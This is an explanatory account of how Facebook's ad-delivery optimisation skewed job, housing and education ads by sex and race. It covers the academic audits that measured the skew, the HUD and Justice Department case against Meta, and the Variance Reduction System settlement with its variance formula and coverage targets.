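Ali and colleagues wrote that skew is not always wrong. A cosmetics ad that reaches mostly women may reinforce a stereotype, but it is unlikely to break the law. They considered skew in job and housing ads potentially illegal discrimination.

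### Is this any different from a newspaper?

One objection is that advertisers have always reached uneven audiences. A landlord who advertises in a golf magazine knows roughly who will see the ad, and nobody expects the magazine to find him other readers.

Ali and colleagues gave three reasons for treating Facebook differently from newspapers. First, a landlord who buys space in a newspaper with a broad readership can be fairly sure of reaching a broad audience, whereas on Facebook he can ask for everyone and still reach a narrow group. Second, anyone can pick up a newspaper aimed at other people and see its ads. Facebook users have no comparable way to see the ads shown to other people. Third, journalists and researchers can search old newspapers for discriminatory patterns, but they could not do this for most ads on Facebook.

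The point about readers seems the most important for housing, since people who never receive an ad do not know that they missed it.

### Possible remedies and Facebook's response

Ali and colleagues suggested several ways to reduce the problem. Facebook could turn off its optimisation for certain ads and show them to a random sample of the advertiser's target audience. It could move housing ads out of the feed and into a separate listing service, like Craigslist, where users search the listings themselves. It could let advertisers set lawful demographic goals of their own. Or it could keep optimising, but make the system satisfy a chosen standard of fairness. The system Meta later built is closest to this last suggestion.

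The budget experiment suggests that turning off Facebook's predictions about who will click might not be enough to remove the skew. If rival advertisers pay more to reach women, a low bid will still lose more of the auctions for women than for men. Showing an ad to a random sample of users would require Facebook to override the auction as well, and someone would have to pay for the more expensive users.

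The April version appeared a few days after the federal government charged Facebook with housing discrimination. Facebook had replied that the government had "no evidence" that its delivery system discriminated. The experiments made that position much harder to defend, although they did not show that any real tenant had missed an ad.

Facebook did not dispute the study's results in its response. In a statement that The Intercept printed, a spokesperson said that the company opposed discrimination in any form and that its changes to targeting were "only a first step". The spokesperson said Facebook had been discussing ad delivery with academics, civil rights experts and industry leaders and was "exploring more changes", but did not specify them.

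Facebook also asked Ali and colleagues to correct their charts, which had given the "fraction of white users in the audience", and they changed the wording to "estimated fraction". The request was reasonable, since the team had inferred race from location. Facebook did not release racial figures that would have let anyone check the estimates.

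## 2019 to 2025: why engagement optimization skews delivery, and what later audits found

Ali and colleagues showed in 2019 that Facebook's software skewed who saw their ads, but they could not inspect it to find out why. Engineers need not have intended the skew, because software that tries to get an advertiser the most clicks for the money can produce one from a small difference in predictions, the prices other advertisers pay, or both.

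### From a small difference to a large one

Suppose an advertiser bids $10 a click, and the platform's model predicts that 1.2% of people in group A and 1.0% of people in group B will click. If we ignore the quality score, the ad is worth 12 cents in an auction for someone in group A ($10 × 0.012 = $0.12) and 10 cents in an auction for someone in group B. For both groups, the best rival ad is worth 11 cents in half of the auctions and 9 cents in the rest.

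The ad wins every auction for group A, because 12 cents beats both rivals. It wins only half of the auctions for group B, when the rival is worth 9 cents. If the groups are equally large and equally active, a 1.2 to 1 ratio in the predictions produces a 2 to 1 ratio in the audience.

The size of the skew depends on how close the rival ads' scores are to the ad's own. If the advertiser bids $12, the ad is worth 14.4 cents for group A and 12 cents for group B, so it wins every auction and the skew disappears. If she bids $8, it is worth 9.6 cents and 8 cents, so it wins half of the auctions for group A and none for group B. In a real market, the rivals' scores vary more smoothly, so these changes would be less abrupt.

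The skew gains the advertiser few extra clicks. Over 1,000 auctions in each group, the $10 bid wins 1,000 impressions in group A and 500 in group B, which should produce 12 + 5 = 17 clicks. If the platform divided the same 1,500 impressions equally, they would produce 9 + 7.5 = 16.5 clicks, only 3% fewer. Still, Corpus and Koenecke (2026) point out in *Into the Unknown* that when groups respond at different rates, equal delivery lowers performance even if the model predicts perfectly. The advertiser would also have to outbid the 11-cent rival to win more auctions for group B.

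### When clicks change the predictions

New clicks update the model's estimates, which can correct a mistake or lock it in. Suppose people in group B would click 1.2% of the time, like group A, and the model's estimate of 1.0% is too low. The ad's first 500 impressions in group B should produce about six clicks, enough to raise the estimate. But the chance of getting four or fewer is more than one in four. If the model relied on those clicks alone, four would lower its estimate to 0.8%. The ad would then be worth 8 cents and lose every auction for group B, so the model would get no more clicks from that group and its estimate would stay too low.

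An overestimate is easier to correct, because the ad keeps appearing to people who do not click on it. Errors that exclude a group can therefore last longer than errors that favour it.

A real model learns from many ads at once, and a platform can show some ads partly to gather data, so bad luck with a single ad should matter less than this. Feedback also cannot be the whole explanation, because in the 2019 picture experiments the skew appeared before many people had a chance to respond.

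### Some people cost more to reach

Price can skew an ad's audience even when the model predicts the same click rate for everyone. Suppose the rate is 1.1% for both men and women, so a bid of $10 per click makes the ad worth 11 cents in every auction. The best rival ad is always worth 9 cents in auctions for men. In auctions for women, it is worth 9 cents half of the time and 12 cents the other half, because shops bid more to reach women. The ad wins every auction for men and half of those for women, so it is again delivered to men at twice the rate.

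In *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2018) offered this explanation for how Facebook delivered an ad about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They ran the ad in 191 countries and targeted men and women over 18. Men received about 2.5 million impressions and women about 2.0 million. The gap was widest among people aged 35 to 44, where men received 45% more impressions than women.

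The researchers first looked for other causes of the gap. Women did not use Facebook less than men. The gap was no larger in countries where women had less schooling or participated less in the labour market. Women who saw the ad clicked on 0.167% of impressions, compared with 0.131% for men, so a lack of interest among women did not seem to explain the gap.

Women's click rates may overstate how interested the average woman was. If women cost more to reach, a fixed bid will tend to win only the auctions for women whom the model rates as most likely to click, and those women would click more often than women in general.

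The best evidence for the price explanation is the bids Facebook recommended to advertisers. On average, it suggested bidding about 5 cents more for women, and the average suggested bid was 45 cents. But these premiums only loosely match who saw the ad. The estimated premium was about 8 cents for women over 55 and 3 cents for women aged 45 to 54, yet men's lead in impressions was smaller in the older group (22%, compared with 37%).

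The advertiser paid nearly the same price for a click from women and men, about 12 cents. This is consistent with the explanation, because the maximum bid was the same for both and the advertiser paid only for auctions it won. The expensive auctions for women would have gone to other advertisers.

Lambrecht and Tucker also had data from an online retailer, where women who clicked on an ad were more likely than men to add something to their carts. That would give shops a reason to bid more for women. When they ran similar ads on Google's display network, Twitter and Instagram, men received more impressions on all three. Men also clicked more often on Instagram, so price and predicted interest may both have skewed delivery toward men there.

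They call their evidence suggestive, which seems right because they tested only one ad and could not observe rival bids. Tucker said in Scientific American's *Science Career Ads Are Disproportionately Seen by Men* that the same problem would apply to housing. But the study measured only sex and age, so it does not show whether advertisers pay more to reach one race than another.

An advertiser who notices such a skew might try to correct it by running one campaign for men and another for women. Lambrecht and Tucker tried this, but Facebook rejected the ads because its rule against discriminatory targeting does not let job advertisers exclude either sex. Another remedy is to adjust the bid according to each user's sex. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) argues that when the platform does the bidding, this is the platform's responsibility and not each advertiser's.

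### Telling the two causes apart

The paired ads of 2019 help separate the effect of price from the effect of prediction. Other advertisers who pay more to reach women compete with both ads in a pair, so price alone should skew the two ads' audiences about equally.

The method has a gap, because an ad's audience can skew by sex even when the model predicts no difference between the sexes. Suppose the model predicts a 1.3% click rate for one ad and 1.1% for another, for men and women alike. At $10 a click, showing the first ad is worth 13 cents and showing the second is worth 11. If rival ads bid 12 cents to reach women, the first ad can outbid them and the second cannot, so the second ad's audience will contain more men.

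But this can only make an ad's audience lean towards the cheaper group. It cannot explain why the audience for the 2019 supermarket cashier ad was 85% women, unless women already made up 85% of the people available. The audiences for the 2019 job ads differed so much, and in both directions, that the system must have treated the ads as suited to different people.

Price explains the result of the 2019 experiment in which raising an ad's budget increased the share of women in its audience, so both causes seem to be real.

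### Job ads that required the same qualifications

A platform could accept all of this and argue that the skew only reflects real differences between people. An employer wants applicants who can do the job, and if more men than women are trained for it, an ad delivered to trained people will reach more men. American employment law allows some preferences based on the genuine requirements of a job.

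*Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) tested whether differences in qualifications could explain gender skew in ad delivery. The researchers advertised pairs of real jobs that required similar qualifications but were at employers or in industries with very different shares of women. For example, delivering pizza for Domino's takes much the same skills as delivering groceries for Instacart, so if the Instacart ad reaches a larger share of women, qualifications cannot be the reason.

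The team ran the ads on Facebook and LinkedIn in February 2021, using lists of North Carolina voters with roughly equal numbers of men and women. The text was gender-neutral, and the pictures showed company logos or offices. The team gave each ad a budget of $50 and asked the platforms to show it to people likely to act on it. The team ran every pair three times on each platform, with a different audience each time.

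| Job | Employers compared | Women in the workforce | Facebook runs with significant skew | LinkedIn runs with significant skew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's and Instacart | 2% and over 50% | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Software engineer | Nvidia and Netflix | 19% and 35% | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Car or jewellery sales | Leith Automotive and Reeds Jewelers | 18% and 62% (industry figures) | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

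On Facebook, the ad for the employer or industry with more women reached a higher share of women in all nine runs. The gaps were far too large to put down to chance. A standard error is roughly the size of gap that chance alone would typically produce. The threshold for significance was 1.96 standard errors, and each gap for the sales jobs was at least 11.

LinkedIn delivered ads for the same vacancies without much skew, so advertising these jobs does not inevitably produce a large skew. The LinkedIn evidence is less precise, however, because LinkedIn did not report viewers' sex. The team inferred it from viewers' counties, but in one set of runs LinkedIn withheld the county for 31% to 43% of viewers. In one run, women made up 54% of the identifiable viewers of the Instacart ad and 49% of those who saw the Domino's ad, a gap too small to distinguish from chance with so few people. *Auditing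 for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Heidemann, 2024) showed that errors in inferring people's demographic groups can make an audit miss real skew.

The team then changed the objective on Facebook from reaching people likely to act to showing the ads to as many people as possible. The gaps shrank, but seven of the nine runs still showed significant skew. Asking for engagement seems to make the skew worse, but an advertiser cannot eliminate it by choosing another objective. This weakens the defence that the platform was only doing what the advertiser had requested.

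The experiment's design accounts for differences in qualifications but not in interest. Women may be more likely than equally qualified men to click on an ad for a job selling jewellery, but the experiment did not measure whether they are. Imana and colleagues argue that a platform may still have a duty to prevent the skew, because it controls how its software optimizes for clicks.

A housing version of this test would use ads for two similar apartments at the same rent, in neighbourhoods with different racial make-ups. If the ads reached different racial groups, the platform could not attribute the difference to what people could afford. None of the later audits included such a test.

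### College ads

In *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024) applied the same approach to race. Black students made up 25% of enrolment at American for-profit colleges and 14% at public ones. The team paired three for-profit colleges with three public ones that also offered online degrees and were not very selective. One pair was Strayer University, where 79% of students were Black, and Colorado State University, where 7% were.

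The ads ran between April 2023 and April 2024. Each audience came from a list of 15,000 Black and 15,000 white voters in North Carolina. As in 2019, the team inferred race from media markets and repeated each comparison with the races swapped between places. Its neutral ads showed a campus or logo but no faces, and their headlines differed only in the college's name.

In all six runs, Black users made up a larger share of the for-profit college's audience than of the public college's. The difference was statistically significant in all but one run, which used the pair of colleges whose student bodies differed least by race.

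The team next ran ads modelled on the colleges' own, with a Black face for the for-profit college and a white face for the public one. The gap grew in every pair. For Strayer and Colorado State, it rose from 7 percentage points in one neutral run to 11 in a run with realistic ads. So an advertiser's choice of picture can add to a skew that exists without it.

A final set of ads promoted three private universities whose marketing or recruitment had drawn legal scrutiny. An ad for DeVry University reached an audience that was 52% Black, while the Colorado State ad paired with it reached one that was 44% Black. The private university's ad reached the audience with the larger Black share in all three pairs, and the difference was statistically significant in two.

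Studies have found that students at for-profit colleges default on loans more often and earn less than comparable students elsewhere. The worry with ads for these colleges is therefore that a group will see too many of them, whereas with housing ads it is that a group will miss an opportunity.

Imana and colleagues could not fully control for familiarity with a college, which they accept might affect how people respond. Black users could therefore simply be more interested in Strayer. But for-profit colleges have a history of aiming their recruitment at racial minorities, so some of that familiarity may come from past advertising. A model trained on the resulting clicks could continue the pattern even after a college decided to advertise to everyone equally.

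### Audits published in 2025 and 2026

By the time the college ads ran, Meta had begun correcting the delivery of housing ads, but not education ads. In a test of that correction published in 2025, Imana and colleagues also ran copies of their ads without it, and these copies show how Meta's ordinary delivery still worked. The ads were for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. The researchers chose them because their delivery might skew, so the results don't measure how unevenly Meta delivers a typical ad.

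They estimated what share of each ad's impressions would have to move between Black and white users to match the racial mix of the people eligible to see it. Without the correction, that share was above 10% in all 18 runs that measured race. Black users received 60% to 65% of impressions for the hair product, compared with an estimated 42% if delivery had been even.

Skew by gender was much smaller. The equivalent figure was below 5% in 15 of 18 runs, even though golf and hair products are not gender-neutral subjects. Meta may have changed its models since 2019, or these ads may have appealed to men and women about equally, but the experiment was not designed to distinguish between these explanations.

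Skew has also appeared in a real campaign that wasn't designed as an experiment. Corpus and Koenecke worked with an American state agency that was advertising help for small businesses on Google Search. The agency wanted an audience that was half men and half women, but between April and November 2024 its ads consistently skewed towards users whom Google labelled male. The cause is harder to identify than in an experiment, because more men may have searched for the relevant terms and Google could not assign a sex to some users.

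In *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, an October 2026 interview published by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, the campaign lawyer Berty Bannor said that the Dutch human rights institute had found that Meta discriminated by sex in showing job ads. She described a test in which the campaign group Global Witness took real vacancies from the job site Indeed and advertised them on Facebook with neutral words and pictures. Facebook still showed the ads selectively by sex.

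There is therefore strong evidence that uncorrected ad delivery on Meta remained skewed by race after 2019, at least until the college tests ended in April 2024 and probably later. These measurements all predate the second half of 2025, so they cannot show how Meta's newest models select audiences.

Skewed delivery has become harder to check for in housing ads because Meta requires advertisers to declare them, and declaring an ad turns on the correction. Imana and colleagues used ads for other products because an undeclared housing ad would have broken Meta's rules and put their future ads at risk.

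## 2019 to 2022: from the government's charge to a court-approved settlement

The federal case against Facebook began before Ali and colleagues published their experiments. HUD filed a complaint in August 2018 and a formal charge in March 2019, and the Justice Department then took over. It sued in June 2022 and on the same day filed a settlement in which the company, by then renamed Meta, promised to build a new system.

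### HUD's complaint and charge

HUD's Secretary can file a complaint when an issue is national in scope or when the department knows of no injured person willing to come forward, as HUD (2018) explained when it announced its complaint against Facebook. This power is useful in ad delivery cases because people rarely know which ads they were not shown. The complaint started an investigation but did not establish that Facebook had broken the law.

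HUD's main concern at this stage was targeting. It objected that a landlord could hide an ad from women, from people interested in "mobility scooter" or from whole ZIP codes. HUD also alleged, in a line quoted in *Facebook Ads ‘Unlawfully Discriminate’ by Race, Gender, and Disability, HUD Complaint Charges* (Kelleher, 2018), that Facebook delivered housing ads to some users and not others because of their "actual or imputed protected traits". HUD seems to have meant that Facebook was carrying out advertisers' choices.

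By March 2019 HUD was accusing Facebook of making such choices itself. HUD's *Charge of Discrimination* divided the process into targeting and delivery, and used the terms "eligible audience" and "actual audience", which the settlement later adopted. HUD alleged that Facebook alone picked the actual audience and, in doing so, considered sex and close proxies for the other protected characteristics, such as the pages people visit and the things they buy.

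HUD was already alleging that ads could reach a skewed audience even when advertisers targeted broadly. It said that a landlord who asked for a diverse audience would not get one if the system predicted that some groups were more likely to respond. Targeting the missing group would not help, HUD alleged, because the system might then not deliver the ad at all.

The lawyers also raised price. They quoted an old help page where Facebook told advertisers that the system would automatically spend more of the budget on men if there were "more and cheaper opportunities among men than women". Lambrecht and Tucker had inferred much the same from their careers ad.

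HUD issued the charge on 28 March 2019, six days before Ali and colleagues released their first results. HUD included no test results of its own in the charge. It alleged that housing ads had reached audiences of tens of thousands of people, nearly all men or nearly all women, but did not say whether the advertisers had asked for such audiences.

Facebook's reply that HUD had no evidence of discriminatory delivery was weak, because the company held the best evidence and had kept it from HUD. A spokesperson told PropPublica that the company had declined, for privacy reasons, to give HUD data on who was seeing ads. In the Associated Press' *US charges Facebook with high-tech housing discrimination* (2019), Facebook complained that HUD had wanted user data "without adequate safeguards". The privacy concern was fair, but it did not rule out counting viewers by group, the approach the settlement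 later took.

HUD brought the charge a week after Facebook announced its settlement with the National Fair Housing Alliance. A HUD official told the Associated Press that the department still had a responsibility to act until it could verify that the discrimination had ended.

### Three years of negotiation

One of HUD's administrative law judges would normally have heard the charge, but the U.S. Code's *Enforcement by Secretary* gives each side 20 days to choose a federal court instead. Facebook did so on 16 April 2019, 19 days after the charge. The choice carried some risk, since HUD (2019) had pointed out that a federal judge could also award punitive damages. It also required the Justice Department to take over the case and sue.

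The Justice Department had 30 days to sue. The two sides agreed to pause, or toll, the deadline and eventually set it at 21 June 2022, the day the department sued. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Joint Motion for Approval* (2022), filed jointly with Meta, states that the two sides had negotiated for over three years. Neither the charge nor the private settlement required Facebook to change its delivery of housing ads in the meantime.

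### The government's own tests

By 2022 the government had test results, which HUD's charge had lacked. The U.S. Department of Justice described an experiment with real, randomly selected ads for single-family homes in two neighbouring towns in the Southern District of New York. One town was more than 60% African-American and the other was more than 90% white.

The government placed more than 150 ads, and Facebook showed them more than 80,000 times. The eligible audience lived near the two towns but not in them. It contained equal numbers of Black and white users, whom the government had matched by income, sex and age.

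Ads for homes in the mostly white town went disproportionately to white users, and ads for homes in the mostly Black town to Black users. The government reported that further tests ruled out users' existing interest in one town or the other as the cause. Similar tests outside the district also found racial disparities.

These tests come closer than the 2019 academic experiment did to traditional racial steering, in which an estate agent shows white buyers one neighbourhood and Black buyers another. They also used many real ads, whereas Ali and colleagues wrote four housing ads of their own. Matching people by income only partly accounts for the difference in house prices between the towns, because two families with the same income can have very different savings.

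The larger weakness is that the government published no percentages to show the size of the steering, which it called "substantial and highly statistically significant." It also did not explain how it knew users' race, and Meta never had to respond to the tests in court.

### The three theories

The complaint covered three parts of Facebook's system. For each one the government alleged both intentional discrimination and disparate impact.

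| Part of the system | Main allegation | Disparate impact alleged on | What the settlement required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trait-based targeting | Until at least 2019, Facebook gave housing advertisers categories based on protected characteristics | Protected groups in general | Keep the 2019 limits and let the government review new categories |
| Lookalike tools | Software found similar users partly by protected characteristics, even after the 2019 changes | "At least" sex | Stop offering these tools for housing ads |
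| Delivery algorithms | Software used protected characteristics to help decide which eligible users saw an ad | "At least" race | Build a system to reduce the skew |

Facebook had already dealt with much of the first problem in 2019, but the government argued that the company could easily reverse those changes and that they did not always work. It alleged that in April 2021 advertisers could still target credit ads with options that Facebook had said were prohibited.

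The government asked for damages and for steps to put victims, as nearly as practicable, in the position they would have been in without the discrimination, but it got neither. Compensating victims would have been hard because someone would first have had to work out who had missed which ads.

Meta denied the allegations and also disputed that the Fair Housing Act applied to the conduct at issue. No judge ever ruled on this broader defence.

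### What Meta agreed to

Judge John Koeltl, who also handled the National Fair Housing Alliance's suit, signed the settlement on 26 June 2022, five days after the two sides filed it. The court entered it the next day, according to the docket in *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

The judge's approval is not evidence that Meta discriminated. According to the joint U.S. Department of Justice memorandum, a judge asks only whether such a settlement is fair and reasonable and whether its orders would harm the public interest, and should leave policy to the government. But because the court entered the agreement as a judgment, Meta would be disobeying a court order if it broke the terms.

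Meta's main duty, set out in paragraph 10, was to develop a Variance Reduction System (VRS) to reduce "variances" between the eligible audience and the actual audience of each housing ad. A variance is roughly the gap between the mix of people who could have received the ad's impressions and the mix of those who did. Meta would measure it for sex, which users state in their profiles, and for race or ethnicity, which it would estimate from surnames and places of residence.

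Unlike the 2019 limits on targeting, this remedy required Meta to change who saw the ads. Meta could leave its prediction models unchanged if something else corrected the result.

The VRS addresses only one of the delivery failures that the U.S. Department of Justice had alleged, which was that Meta left the output uncorrected. The settlement did not require Meta to clean up the data from the years of discriminatory targeting or retrain the models, so the output could need correction indefinitely.

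The duty covers ads for specific homes and for mortgages, home insurance and appraisals on Facebook, Instagram and Messenger. The complaint also described ads that Facebook places in other companies' apps through its Audience Network, but the settlement's definition of Meta's platforms does not cover these.

Meta also had to keep checking ads before approval to find housing ads that advertisers had not declared. Every four months it would report how many ads it had sampled, how many housing ads its checks had missed and how many other ads they had wrongly flagged. These checks matter because the VRS can only correct an ad that Meta recognises as a housing ad.

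By the end of 2022 Meta had to stop delivering housing ads through Special Ad Audiences, which Sapiezynski and colleagues had found to be nearly as skewed as Lookalike Audiences, the tool it replaced. Meta also could not bring back Lookalike Audiences for housing ads.

If Meta wanted to add a targeting category for housing ads, the government had 30 days to object, and Meta could not add a disputed category without the court's approval. The Alliance never had this power. But the government could object only under the 2019 test, which was based on a category's name and not on who was in it.

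Meta also paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Act. At its 2021 rate, Meta earned that much from advertising about every 32 seconds, and the 2019 private settlement had cost Facebook about 17 times as much. The penalty was too small to matter to Meta, so the value of the 2022 settlement depended almost entirely on the VRS.

### A remedy that did not exist yet

When the parties signed the settlement, Meta had not finished the VRS, and the two sides had not agreed how much it should reduce the skew. The settlement gave them until 16 December 2022 to agree on targets and gave Meta until 31 December to put the system into use. In the meantime, Meta had to meet the government every month to discuss its tests.

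If the two sides agreed on targets, the settlement would last four years from the date the court entered it. If not, the whole settlement would become void at the end of the year and both sides would return to their earlier legal positions.

In a press release on the day of the filing, *United States Attorney Resolves Groundbreaking Suit Against Meta Platforms, Inc*, the U.S. Department of Justice presented this decision as its own and said it would take Meta to court if it concluded that the system was not good enough. The two sides are on more equal terms in the settlement itself, because either could have ended the deal by refusing to agree.

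Both sides had reasons to avoid a trial. The government would have been trying its first case on algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act, against a company that denied the Act applied. Meta would have gone to trial after spending six months showing the government how far it could reduce the skew.

Leaving the numerical targets until later made some sense, because any target set in June 2022 would have been a guess, and a bad guess could have been meaningless or impossible to meet. But targets set later may reflect what the company's software can achieve rather than how much skew the Act allows, which is the legal question.

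The parties reached an agreement in principle by 29 December but needed slightly longer than planned to finish, so the judge gave them until 9 January 2023. On that day the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) told him, on behalf of both sides, that they had agreed on targets for the share of housing ads that must have low variance. The settlement would therefore run until 27 June 2026.

### What the government gave up

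The government released its claims against Meta on the day the VRS went into use. The release covers all Fair Housing Act claims related to the charge or the complaint, up to the date the settlement took effect. Meta did not have to meet any target first, and its first compliance report was not due for another four months. If the system failed, the government could enforce the settlement but could not revive the old claims.

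The government also promised not to bring a related lawsuit under the Act while the settlement lasted. Neither promise bound private individuals, who could still sue Meta.

### Seven protected characteristics, two measurements

The complaint alleged discrimination on all seven grounds in the Fair Housing Act, but the VRS corrects only for sex and for estimated race or ethnicity. Ethnicity overlaps with national origin, and race with colour, but the system does not directly correct for religion, disability or familial status.

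Balancing an audience by sex and race does not balance it by other traits. Suppose 1,000 people are eligible to see an ad for a two-bedroom apartment. Half are women, and 40% of each sex have children at home. If the ad reached 100 men and 100 women, and only 10% of them had children, its variance by sex would be zero even though it reached only 20 of the 400 people with children.

The settlement does not explain the choice. Ease of measurement is probably part of the reason. Facebook asks every user's sex, and there is a standard method for estimating race, but few people state a disability in their profiles. This explanation is less convincing for familial status, because the U.S. Department of Justice noted that some users state it and that Facebook had sorted users into categories such as "parents with toddlers".

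The evidence may be a better explanation. The government's tests of delivery were about race, and the best evidence on lookalike tools was about sex. The government reported no tests showing that delivery skewed by religion or disability.

The government gave up its past claims about delivery for all seven characteristics, but the settlement does not correct delivery for religion, disability or familial status. For those three, the government got limits on targeting and the end of Special Ad Audiences.

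### If Meta missed the targets

Every four months Meta had to report whether it had met the targets, and an outside reviewer had to verify the report. If the reviewer could not verify it, Meta had to explain the likely cause and what it would do about it. If Meta did not yet know the cause, it had another 30 days to find out.

Missing the targets for one period had no further consequence, but after two misses in a row, either side could start the settlement's dispute procedure. The government had to send Meta a written notice and allow at least 60 days for talks before it could ask the judge to act. If Meta had missed its targets for the periods ending in April and August, the government could not have gone to court over those failures before late October.

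The settlement set no fine for missing a target, but the judge could impose any remedy the law allowed. A company that failed every other time would never have two failures in a row, but the government could still have argued that repeated failures broke the agreement.

The procedure was lenient, but that is easier to defend for a new kind of software than for a familiar duty, since even a company acting in good faith might have missed its first targets. It was also stricter than the 2019 settlement, which set no targets for delivery.

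### How each side described the result

The government called the settlement historic. The case was the Justice Department's first on algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act, and the settlement was the first to put Meta's ad targeting and delivery under court oversight. In the department's January 2023 press release, *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*, Assistant Attorney General Kristen Clarke said the department would ensure that the VRS "addresses and eliminates" discriminatory delivery. Elsewhere in the release, the department said more cautiously that the system would "substantially reduce" the variances, and the settlement itself required only a reduction.

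Meta's account sounded more like a product launch. In *Expanding Our Work on Ads Fairness*, Austin (2022), the company's vice president of civil rights, described more than a year of collaboration with HUD and called the work "unprecedented in the advertising industry". Austin referred to HUD's "concerns" but did not mention the lawsuit or the penalty.

He also promised more than the settlement required. The new method would cover age, which the Act does not protect, and Meta would use it for job and credit ads too. Meta launched the VRS for job and credit ads in the United States in October 2023 and said it would soon do so for housing and job ads in Canada, according to an update to *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023). The settlement's targets apply only to housing ads shown in the United States, so Meta did not have to let the reviewer check the other ads.

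Peter Romer-Friedman, a civil rights lawyer who had brought several cases against Facebook, was more critical. Earlier negotiations had failed to hold the company accountable for algorithmic bias, and he told ProPublica in June 2022 that eliminating it had never been "a question of feasibility", only of will. The system did not yet exist, so he could not have known how well it would work. But Meta had it running less than seven months later, after more than three years under no order to build one.

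## 2022 to January 2023: agreeing on how to measure the skew

To set targets, Meta and the Justice Department had to agree on how to measure the gap between an ad's eligible and actual audiences, how small that gap had to be, and for what share of ads. Meta also needed a way to count its users by race, because it does not ask them their race.

### Eligible ratio, delivery ratio and variance

The calculation starts with the eligible audience, whose members do not all count equally. Under the settlement between Meta and the U.S. Department of Justice, each one counts in proportion to the number of ads he or she saw on Meta's platforms in the last 30 days. A group's eligible ratio is its share of the total:

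**eligible ratio = ads shown to the group's eligible members ÷ ads shown to all eligible users**

Suppose 100 men and 100 women are eligible to see an ad, and in the past month each man saw 300 ads and each woman saw 200. Women account for 20,000 of the 50,000 ad views, so their eligible ratio is 40%, although they are half of the eligible people. The weighting makes some sense because a person who scrolls for two hours a day gives an ad more chances to appear than one who logs in once a week.

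The sources differ on which ads count towards the weights. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023), the first report by the consulting firm that checked Meta's figures, describes them as housing ads. The settlement, which is the text that binds Meta, specifies ads of any kind. If past housing ads went mostly to white users, weighting by housing ads would give those users more weight and build the old skew into the standard for new ads.

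The delivery ratio is simpler. It is a group's share of the impressions of the housing ad itself. Variance combines the gaps between the two ratios:

**variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |delivery ratio − eligible ratio|**

The vertical bars mean that a shortfall counts the same as an excess. Meta calculates one variance for sex, with two groups, and another for race or ethnicity, with four. Here is an invented example for race:

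| | White | Hispanic | Black | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible ratio | 60% | 18% | 14% | 8% |
| Delivery ratio | 50% | 20% | 24% | 6% |
| Gap (percentage points) | 10 | 2 | 10 | 2 |

The gaps add up to 24 points. The formula halves that total because moving an impression from one group to another narrows both groups' gaps, so the variance is 12%. If the ad had 1,000 impressions, Meta would have to move 120 of them to match the eligible audience: 100 from Black users to white users, and 20 from Hispanic users to the "other" group.

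*Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), a paper by Meta's engineers, calls this quantity the shuffle distance. The parties' letter to the judge uses a more general name, Earth Mover's Distance. This is the least work needed to reshape one pile of earth into another, where work is the amount of earth moved times how far it travels. Racial groups have no natural order, so a move between any two of them counts as the same distance. The work is then the share of impressions moved, which is the variance.

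This measure compares a single ad with its own eligible audience, so unlike the paired ads of 2019, it does not separate Meta's predictions from other causes of skew. If an ad goes mostly to men because women cost more to reach, the gap counts as variance even if Meta's predictions did not contribute to it. Meta accepted this and designed the system to reduce variance whatever the cause.

### What a small variance can hide

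The parties chose 10% and 5% as the thresholds for variance. Suppose the eligible audience is again 60% white, 18% Hispanic, 14% Black and 8% other, and the ad's impressions go 70% to white users, 18% to Hispanic users, 4% to Black users and 8% to others. The gaps are 10, 0, 10 and 0 points, so the variance is exactly 10% and the ad passes the 10% threshold, even though the Black share has fallen from 14% to 4%, a drop of 71%.

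The formula treats a loss of ten percentage points as equally serious for a large group and a small one. If white users' share fell from 60% to 50%, they would lose only a sixth of it. An ad could reach no one in the "other" group and still pass, because that group's share is only 8%.

A rule based on each group's proportional loss would catch these cases, but its results would be erratic for ads with few impressions. A group that makes up 8% of the audience should get about 24 of an ad's 300 impressions. Even if Meta chose viewers at random, the number would be below 20 or above 28 about a third of the time. The settlement's formula gives small groups little influence, which makes it steadier but is also its main weakness.

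Meta also measures sex and race separately. If an eligible audience is split equally among Black women, Black men, white women and white men, an ad shown only to Black men and white women can have zero variance on both measures even though no Black women see it.

Finally, the formula counts impressions and not people, so repeated showings to the same few users can balance an ad on paper.

### The targets

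The parties did not require every ad to stay within the thresholds. They set targets for coverage, which is the percentage of housing ads with a variance at or below a given threshold. The U.S. Department of Justice gave these targets to the judge in its letter of 9 January 2023:

| Measure | Variance threshold | Impressions per ad | By 30 April 2023 | By 31 August 2023 | By 31 December 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
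| Sex | 10% | At least 300 | 80.6% | 84.8% | 90.2% |
| Sex | 10% | Over 1,000 | 82.6% | 87.2% | 91.7% |
| Sex | 5% | At least 300 | 68.5% | 73.4% | 78.3% |
| Sex | 5% | Over 1,000 | 73.2% | 79.1% | 84.5% |
| Estimated race or ethnicity | 10% | At least 300 | 69.7% | 74.0% | 80.1% |
| Estimated race or ethnicity | 10% | Over 1,000 | 72.2% | 76.1% | 81.0% |
| Estimated race or ethnicity | 5% | At least 300 | 48.5% | 52.6% | 56.8% |
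| Estimated race or ethnicity | 5% | Over 1,000 | 54.3% | 57.5% | 61.0% |

The December figures then applied until the settlement ended. According to Guidehouse, the 2023 figures covered only ads that started and finished within a four-month reporting period. From 2024, Meta intended to include every ad that finished in the period, regardless of when it started.

Even at the final stage, 19% of the larger ads could have a variance by race above 10%, with no limit on how far above. Every ad counts equally toward coverage, whether it has 1,500 impressions or a million. Ads with fewer than 300 impressions had no target, though according to the letter the "vast majority" of ads have more than 1,000.

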